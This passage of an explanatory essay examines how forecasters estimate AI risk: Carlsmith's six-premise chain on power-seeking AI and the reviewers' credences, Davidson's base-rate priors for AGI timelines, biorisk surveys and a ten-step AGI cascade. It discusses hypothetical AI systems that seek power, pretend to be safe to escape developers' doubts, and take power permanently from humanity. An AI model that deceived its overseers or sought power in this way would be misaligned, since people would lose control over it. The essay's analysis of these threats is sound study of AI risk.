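| 3. Building ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
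| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spends little time on the first premise. The 65% is his own forecast, informed by colleagues' research and by surveys, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness look necessary, or at least very useful, for much of the work that people want AI to do. Efficient training methods might also produce these traits whether or not developers want them. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the same work without being APS systems.

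He finds the third premise hard to judge because it compares two difficulties. Machine learning selects systems for how well they perform on measurable tests, and developers don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. He therefore expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. Companies also have reasons, such as regulation and liability, not to release a system they have doubts about. A system could avoid raising those doubts by pretending to be safe, but he isn't sure how common that would be. He gives the premise a probability of 40%.

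If premises 2 and 3 hold, there are probably dangerous systems that people are tempted to use. Many companies and governments could use them, and some will be careless or afraid of falling behind, so the fourth premise gets 65%. The other 35% reflects warnings from smaller accidents, limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake.

Carlsmith gives the fifth premise 40%. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is still very far from the end of human control, but he doesn't go lower because a world that has let things get that far is already in serious trouble. He gives the sixth premise 95%, though he says he has thought little about it. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future without us would put it well below that.

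He also tried to allow for two reasons to doubt the whole argument: such specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He doesn't say how much they changed his numbers, or at which step.

### Judging a step inside its condition

For the fifth premise, Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that humans permanently lose power, assuming that APS systems exist, people have strong reasons to use them, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Without those assumptions, the chained estimate is only 5.4%, because any of the four might be false.

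Suppose a forecaster with the same beliefs forgets the assumptions and writes 5.4% at step 5. The headline figure is then 13.5% × 5.4% × 95%, or 0.7%, which is too low by a factor of more than seven because it counts the first four obstacles twice.

The mistake is easy to make because it takes effort to imagine that things have already gone badly and judge the next step from there. Earlier steps are also evidence about later ones. If people have deployed dangerous systems despite the warnings, they are probably worse at coordinating than we would have guessed, and the estimate for step 5 should go up. Carlsmith notes this difficulty himself, and some critics argue that long chains generally bias the final figure downward.

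As a partial check, he rebuilt the argument with three premises. The first is still 65%. The second is the old premise 3 without the assumption of strong incentives, and his credence in it drops from 40% to 35%. The weighted average of conditional probabilities shows what he must believe about a world with weak incentives, where x is his credence in the premise there:

35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × x

This makes x 15%. So his credence in the same claim about the difficulty of building safe systems is 40%, 35% or 15%, depending on what he assumes about incentives.

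Carlsmith assigns 20% to the third premise of the short version, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. Strictly, this should be at least as high as the 5.1% from the long version, because the short version requires fewer things to be true. But he treats differences of a percentage point or so as noise, and says his central estimate ranges from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

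### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the separate premises. In an essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explained the change more by what his old numbers implied than by any particular new evidence. Dividing the original 5% by the 65% for premise 1 gives about 8%, so he had committed himself to being 92% confident that humanity would be all right once APS systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

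Faster AI progress can't explain the whole revision. By the same division, if he had become certain of premise 1 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have raised his estimate for a later step or for routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

A person with consistent credences can't think one of them is more than 50% likely to double later. If a credence of 5% had a better-than-even chance of rising to 10% or more, the average of its possible later values would be above 5%, so the person should raise it now. Carlsmith more than doubled his own credence within about a year. He allows that new evidence may have justified the change, but he thinks the first number may have been wrong.

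In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. This estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six-premise route, so it doesn't show whether his estimate for 2070 has changed since 2022.

### The superforecasters' chain

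Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, asked 21 of them to estimate the probabilities of the same premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. They made their final revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023): 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

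The superforecasters thought a dangerous situation was more likely to arise than Carlsmith did, but far less likely to escalate. Their first three estimates multiply to 42%, double his 21%. Their last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%, so their full chain comes to 0.2%.

Much of the difference comes from step 5, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%. Someone who expects governments to react forcefully to a trillion-dollar disaster could defend 5%. But a forecaster who mistakenly judged the step on its own might also write 5%, and we can't tell from the median which happened. The gap at step 6 is different because Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, where a forecasting record counts for less. If his 95% for that step replaced their 40%, the product of their estimates would be 0.5%.

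When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two numbers can differ even if each forecaster's direct answer equals the product of their own estimates for the premises. In an invented example, three people judge a two-step chain. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. It isn't possible to tell from the published medians alone how much of the fivefold gap arises in this way.

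Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much weight to give their record on questions decades away. He also already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures than his.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy also invited individual reviewers to estimate the premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021, later updated) collects the twelve reviews whose writers allowed publication. The overall figures range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table leaves out two reviewers who did not estimate all of the first five premises separately.

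| Forecaster | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical reviewer | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
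| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
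| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the two missing reviewers, gave the highest figure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praises the report but thinks 5% is much too low. His three steps were 85% for the first premise, 95% for something close to the third, and 95% for catastrophe once people deploy such systems. The other missing reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave a figure below 0.001%.

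People can agree on the overall figure while disagreeing about the separate steps. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 but would probably do great damage if they were hard to make safe. The engineer is nearly sure the systems will be feasible and expects early warnings to prevent large-scale harm. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow and neither changed any other estimate, Wallace's figure would rise to around 20%, while the engineer's would stay between 2% and 3%.

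Daniel Kokotajlo and the most sceptical reviewer give overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than three million. They almost agree about when APS systems will be feasible, and both give the last premise 98%, but their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on premise 3 and 190 on premise 5. Research on how hard it is to make such systems safe, or on how people would regain control after a failure, could therefore do far more to settle their dispute than another forecast of when AI will arrive.

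Modest differences on several premises can also produce a large difference in the final figure. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same credences as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his estimates for the other three were lower by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9. Multiplied together, these factors come to almost 10, so his final figure was 0.5% instead of Carlsmith's 5%.

When Carlsmith shared his draft, some readers objected to the whole method. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he replied that people who rejected his 5% would mostly reject his credences for particular premises. The table largely supports him, because multiplying the estimates gives the overall figure, or close to it, for every individual reviewer except Kokotajlo. But some of the reviewers may have calculated their overall figure by multiplying, which makes this support weaker.

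### Definitions and hidden requirements

A chain also requires people to define outcomes more precisely. "Over $1 trillion of damage" leaves less room for interpretation than "AI does serious harm". Carlsmith's premises are still loosely worded in places, and the exercise exposed some of this. One superforecaster gave two different forecasts because "strategic awareness" could have two meanings, and Carlsmith had to average them. The superforecasters also put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, but that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, at only 40%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap. Someone who asked only about "advanced AI" would not have learned which of the two the respondents had in mind.

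Carlsmith argues that people who forecast the conclusion directly, or squeeze the argument into very few premises, can also easily overlook how many things have to happen. For six steps to multiply to 50%, they must average about 89% each (0.89^6 ≈ 0.5). A person who says "fifty-fifty" may never have considered whether they are that confident about every step. Such confidence isn't absurd, and Kokotajlo's estimates come close to it.

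Researchers can also gather evidence for one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) reviews evidence for claims closely related to the six premises, including that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals and that some of those systems will seek power.

### Routes outside the chain

The 5% covers only futures in which all six premises are true, but a catastrophe could still happen if one or more were false. Carlsmith notes, for example, that researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might also accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power. If his credences are right, the product is therefore a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking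 AI by 2070. He would add "maybe" one or two percentage points for the other routes, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled.

In the discussion of the draft, he explained why he added only one or two percentage points for routes outside the chain. Almost any takeover by AI involves premises 4, 5 and 6, and premise 1 is a weak requirement, so premises 2 and 3 are the most likely to be false if the catastrophe still happens. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they did make up half, the chain's 5% would imply a total of 10%, whereas the points he added make the outside routes only 16–28% of the total.

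Kokotajlo's estimates leave much more room for routes that the premises miss, or for distrust of the method. His six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. He worried about the effect of splitting the argument into many stages, so we can't read all of the extra 21 percentage points as an estimate of those other routes.

Carlsmith's figure would omit some of what people mean by p(doom) even if it were perfectly adjusted for other power-seeking routes. It excludes catastrophes after 2070 and those in which AI gives a few people too much power rather than taking power itself. In his review, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI and about 35–40% from AI by any route.

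## Where does the starting base rate come from?

Any chain needs a first number, and Carlsmith's 65% for the feasibility of APS systems was his own forecast. A forecaster who wants a less subjective starting point can look for a base rate, but counting past successes doesn't help with AGI. Nobody has built it, so the count gives a rate of zero however many years it covers. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) that the same method would rule out every technology that nobody has invented yet.

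So the forecaster has to count similar cases instead, and AGI resembles many things. It is the declared goal of a scientific field, a technology that could transform work, and a very hard problem in computer science. Each description suggests a different set of past cases with a different rate of success, and no fact about AGI settles which set is right. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. Car insurers face it too, but they can check which grouping of drivers best predicts next year's accidents. AGI forecasters can't run a similar check because AGI will arrive for the first time only once, if at all.

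### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate a probability from a bare record of successes and failures. Suppose that each year of research is a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the probability that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all the values of p gives

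P(first n trials all fail) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1)

In the same way, the probability that the first n + 1 trials all fail is 1/(n + 2). By the chain rule, dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next trial fails when the first n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that it succeeds is what remains:

P(success on the next trial, given n failures) = 1 / (n + 2)

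By the same division, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

AI research is usually said to begin with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66, or 1.5%, that AGI arrives in 2021, and 16/81, or about 20%, that it arrives in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036.

The rule gives less reasonable results for earlier dates. With no failures yet, 1/(n + 2) is one half, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Changing only the length of a trial would have changed the ten-year figure to 99% with one-month trials or 83% with two-year trials.

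After 64 years of failure, counting trials in months rather than years makes little difference, as both give about 20% for 2036. But Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial raises the figure to 71%. The start date also matters. Counting from 2000, when a computer with roughly the power of a human brain could first be bought for a billion dollars, gives 43%, and counting from 1800 gives 7%.

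Laplace's rule also implies that something that has lasted for a given time has about an even chance of ending within the same length of time again. Davidson's counterexample is a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to come down in the next month, because we know how long buildings usually last, and the rule doesn't take that knowledge into account.

### Adding some information to the prior

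In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research and computation went into AI each year, and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The answer is a "semi-informative prior", which is based on common sense and some history, but not on what AI systems can do.

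His method keeps Laplace's trials and changes the starting belief. Laplace's rule is equivalent to imagining, before the real trials begin, one trial that succeeded and one that failed. Davidson lets the forecaster choose how many imaginary trials there are and what share of them succeed. If v of them succeed out of a total of v × N, the probability of success on the first real trial is 1/N. After n real failures the total is v × N + n, of which v are successes, so

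P(success on the next trial) = v / (v × N + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The number of imaginary successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail, the estimate falls to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1 and to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson finds the first change too large and the second too small. He mostly sets v to 1, which gives 1/200 in this example.

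His central value for N is 300. After the 64 failures up to 2020, the formula gives 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, for 2021. The chance of getting through all 16 years to 2036 without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves 4.2% for AGI by 2036.

If research had begun only in 2021, the same prior would have given 16/315, or 5.1%, so 64 years of failure lower the estimate by less than a fifth. Someone who expected the project to take centuries would not be very surprised that it isn't finished. Under Laplace's prior, the same failures cut the 16-year figure from 94% to 20%. Davidson concludes that the failures count against very confident forecasts but give little support to the argument that AGI can't be near because people have tried for so long. An estimate of around 1% has to come mainly from a belief that the goal was extremely hard to begin with.

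### Four classes and a choice among them

The result therefore depends heavily on the first-trial probability, and this is where reference classes come in. Davidson uses four.

| Reference class | What he takes from it | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years to completion | at least 1/3,000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
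| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | 10 attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | two in history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a year | about 1/170 |

He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. He picked these classes because he could get a number out of them, so they may not be the most relevant. The best data are on mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least like AGI. His 11 examples from the class he finds most relevant are all successes, so they leave out fields that worked for a century and failed. He tried to correct for this in his cautious estimate, but nobody has a list of the failures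 from which to calculate the correction.

Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Those would presumably give a much lower base rate, although the same list includes flying to the Moon, which people have done. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more.

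### When the trials start and what counts as one

With the first-trial probability at 1/300, moving the start date matters much less than it does under Laplace's rule. A start in 2000 gives a probability of 4.8% by 2036, and a start in 1945, the year of the first digital computer, gives 4.1%. One argument for starting as early as 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began. When Davidson weights the years since then by population, economic growth or technological progress, they count as between 139 and 220 trials, and the probability is about 3%. Counting every year as a full failed trial would cut it to 0.22%, but far less technological progress happened in a year in the ancient world than in a modern one.

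Changing what counts as a trial has more effect. One alternative is to count each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. But he estimates that AI research grows by about 11% a year, so trials happen roughly two and a half times as fast. The 64 years of failure count as about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With N still at 300, the chance of success is 40/499, or 8%. Faster growth adds past failures, which lower the forecast, and future attempts, which raise it, but the attempts matter more when the first-trial probability is this low.

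He also counts trials in computation, with one trial for each 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop an AI system, which gives a probability of 15%. Computation was getting cheaper, and developers were spending more on it. He assumed that it would become another 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion, with equal weight on each. He also put half of the weight on versions that start counting trials late and so include few past failures.

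All these versions unrealistically treat the chance of success as constant from trial to trial, though AGI was surely harder to build in 1957 than in 1997. Davidson therefore tried a model in which AGI needs several independent components, so the chance of finishing them all is very low in the early years and then rises. If the probability of AGI within the first 100 years stays the same, the 2036 figure rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two components and to 6.9% with 100, because probability moves from the early decades to later ones. The model includes no assumption about how many components are still missing, and a forecaster who thinks several are would give a lower probability.

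### Spreading weight over the versions

Davidson gives each version a starting weight, then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. This lowers the weight of versions that made AGI by that date more probable.

For example, two calendar-year versions might start with equal weights, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the other with 1/1,000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 61% (99/163) under the first and 94% (999/1,063) under the second. Dividing each chance by their sum gives new weights of 39% and 61%. The two versions forecast 8.9% and 1.5% by 2036, so the weighted average falls from 5.2% under equal weights to 4.4% under the new ones.

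His full calculation does this with more versions, including one in which AGI is impossible. He ran it with three sets of inputs.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
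| Starting weight: computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight: AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He says the starting weights come from intuition. The low and high columns each combine several inputs shifted in the same direction, so he considers them quite extreme. Even so, the range from 1% to 18% covers only one method and the choices that one careful person found plausible.

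### How the 8% has aged

The calculation dates from 2021, and its result has fallen since then simply because more years have passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that his central figure would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. In the simple calendar-year version, if 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures with ten years remaining, so the chance of AGI by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%.

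Forecasts that take AI's progress into account have moved the other way. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, to 2042. Davidson's central calculation gives only a 20% chance by 2100, though its goal is, if anything, easier because it covers only cognitive tasks. Even the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%.

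The gap already existed when the report was new. Epoch AI compared published forecasts, mostly from 2022, and put Davidson's model at 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. Two other models based on broad historical rates gave similar results. One, which extrapolates the pace of important AI discoveries, gave 4% by 2030, and the other, which uses the intervals between the world economy's past shifts to faster growth, gave 3%. Both gave 8% by 2050. Epoch AI also combined forecasts by people who could weigh any evidence they liked, and got 25% by 2030 and 57% by 2050. One team of forecasters had recently moved its dates much earlier, largely because it had come to rely less on models like Davidson's.

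Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point to which people should add other evidence, so this doesn't show that he made a mistake. But the evidence he left out has grown a great deal. AI models now rival superforecasters on questions about the near future, yet his method still counts 2026 as one more year of failure to build AGI, the same as 1957. Someone who starts from his 4.6% and now gives AGI by 2036 a 50% chance must think that the rest of the evidence is about 21 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That may well be right. The base rate is still useful for showing how much such a forecast rests on what AI systems have done rather than on the general history of technology.

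### A base rate for harm

Forecasters disagree about how to count even epidemics, which have a much longer record than AGI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* how teams estimated the chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their base rates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on the period they chose and the epidemics they included. The most common values, 0.3% to 0.35%, imply a chance of more than 20% by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates far below this, usually because of modern medicine, and the final medians were 3.6% for superforecasters and 8.1% for biorisk experts.

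The teams couldn't agree on what counted as a biological weapons event. Some wanted to count only confirmed, successful attacks, while others would have included attempts, suspected attacks, or even cases where someone would have used such a weapon if they had had one. Most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question. This gave a base rate of zero for most of the biological weapons questions, the same difficulty as with AGI.

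The institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them directly for the current risk, and then for the risk if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

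The experts also estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. On these estimates, these two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

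Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the researchers ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then implies a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But an expert who thought this ability was years away may have pictured a world in which AI was also much better at everything else an attacker needs. Its early arrival is a reason both to worry more and to doubt that the test measures what makes an attack possible.

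A follow-up survey suggests that forecasters did not simply switch to the higher number. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental laboratory leaks. The median was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

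The forecasters then learned the result of an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those who could use mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again, the median risk estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their answer. If a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, they would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

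In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reached a similar figure by a different method. He estimated how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, how often the authorities would stop them and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Where there were no past cases, he used rates from other fields. He estimated a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. That fits with the 0.3% figure for all human-caused epidemics, which also includes accidents and attacks by states. But it is weak confirmation, because Righetti also worked on the 2025 survey and drew on forecasting data for his estimates.

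## How are unresolved bottlenecks turned into adjustments?

After choosing a starting probability, a forecaster usually asks which bottlenecks remain. AI might need cheaper chips, a faster way to learn or data that nobody has collected. The forecaster can multiply the estimate by the chance that people overcome the bottleneck before the deadline, or estimate how long that should take and add the time to the expected date. A forecaster can also treat the bottleneck's persistence as evidence and shift the odds by a likelihood ratio. These methods can give very different answers for the same bottleneck.

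### Multiplying ten steps together

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on questions about AI, including how likely AGI was by 2043. Its own panel gave probabilities from about 10% to 45%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the question strictly, as requiring that by 2043 AI already be doing nearly all kinds of human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. An AI scientist as good as any person would not count if it cost too much to run.

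| Step | By 2043, given the earlier steps | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 2. A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | not needed |
| 3. Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 5. Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
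| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| 7. No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| 9. No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| 10. No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

The estimates for 2100 multiply to 41%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer this as evidence that their low figure comes from the short deadline and that the method can also produce high probabilities.

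Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their 60% for algorithms on AI's record with tasks that look much easier than general intelligence. After more than a decade of work, researchers still couldn't make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl. Companies had spent about $100 billion on driverless cars without affecting taxi drivers' jobs. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2022 there was a shortage of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that something basic was missing, though progress was fast and there were 20 years left to find it.

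The learning step depends on how quickly AI can practise. A computer can play millions of chess games in a few hours, but an AI that adjusts its soufflé recipe after each attempt has to wait for each soufflé to bake. People need 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work through this kind of real-time practice. Since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect suitable hardware only shortly before 2043, AI would have to learn mostly from simulations, recordings or many copies practising at once.

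They give running costs the lowest probability. They estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and that matching this on the best chips of 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expect hardware to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, because chip manufacturing is progressing more slowly and energy use is close to physical limits. The rest of the saving must come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. Nobody knows how much it will need, so they give a 10% probability to each of ten levels, from 10^16 to 10^25 calculations a second.

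At the lowest level, hardware has to improve only tenfold to bring the cost well below $25. At the next three levels it has to improve 100-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. They put the chances of at least these improvements at 98%, 48%, 8% and 2%, which gives

10% × (98% + 48% + 8% + 2%) = 15.6%

This sum leaves out combinations that cost exactly $25 an hour. Including them would raise it from 16% to about 25%, so the result depends a good deal on how coarse the categories are. One reason to leave them out is that the $25 also has to cover robots and training.

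A robot that works for 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000 and add no more than $10 to the cost of each hour of work. Manufacturers were already discussing prices in that range, but replacing a tenth of the world's workers would take about 40 million new robots a year, far more than any manufacturer was discussing.

For chips and electricity, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) to more than a billion. They think the industry would almost certainly meet the lowest level, but they give it a 34% chance of supplying 10 million wafers and 100 large power stations, and less than a 1% chance of meeting the highest level. The average across the seven levels is 46%. New chip factories take three to five years to build, so even unlimited money couldn't produce them quickly.

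The probabilities of the last five steps multiply to 38%. For one of these steps, they estimate a 40% chance of a severe war, most probably over Taiwan, where the factories for the most advanced chips are concentrated. They give such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline, so they multiply the two and deduct 30%.

### Objections to the cascade

Critics doubted that these obstacles were separate. Efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips AGI needs, and a cleverer AI can do more with a clumsy robot. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is about 1 in 2.

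Sanders replied that the estimates were conditional and that the chip forecast already averaged over a wide range of computing needs. This answer is fair for steps 3 and 5, where a low need for computation makes up for weak hardware or slow construction. It is weaker for robots, because the essay gives the same 60% whether AI turns out barely good enough to control them or far better.

Another objection was that a war would make AGI harder to build, but not impossible. Sanders pointed out that the 70% is the chance that war doesn't delay AGI past 2043, which is higher than the chance of peace. He and Allyn-Feuer expect that if AGI arrives in time, it will be in the last few years before the deadline, so even a short delay could matter. But the cascade only has steps for events that could slow AI down, and a conflict over Taiwan might also lead governments to spend heavily on AI. One critic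 gave about a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

Critics also thought that thousands of copies could learn in parallel, so practice need not take long. Sanders was open to a higher probability for this step, but he thought real-world feedback would remain slow and expensive, as it had for driverless cars. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate of the brain's computation somewhat. Lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the running-cost step. With the other estimates unchanged, the final figure would be 0.65% to 0.9%.

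Both sides saw their main disagreement as being about how quickly AI would speed up its own development. If AI systems took over research, they might solve the problems of cost, robots and chips much sooner than past trends imply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped people make more of the same technology, yet each took decades to transform the economy. They add that millions of clever people could already work on AI but don't because nobody is paying them to, and that AI researchers that cost as much as human ones wouldn't change that.

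### Which steps have moved since 2023

Later progress is most relevant to algorithms and learning. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI companies now train models on problems that other models have generated and checked, and in simulated environments where a model can practise billions of times. This is the kind of fast learning step 2 requires, though it works best for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.

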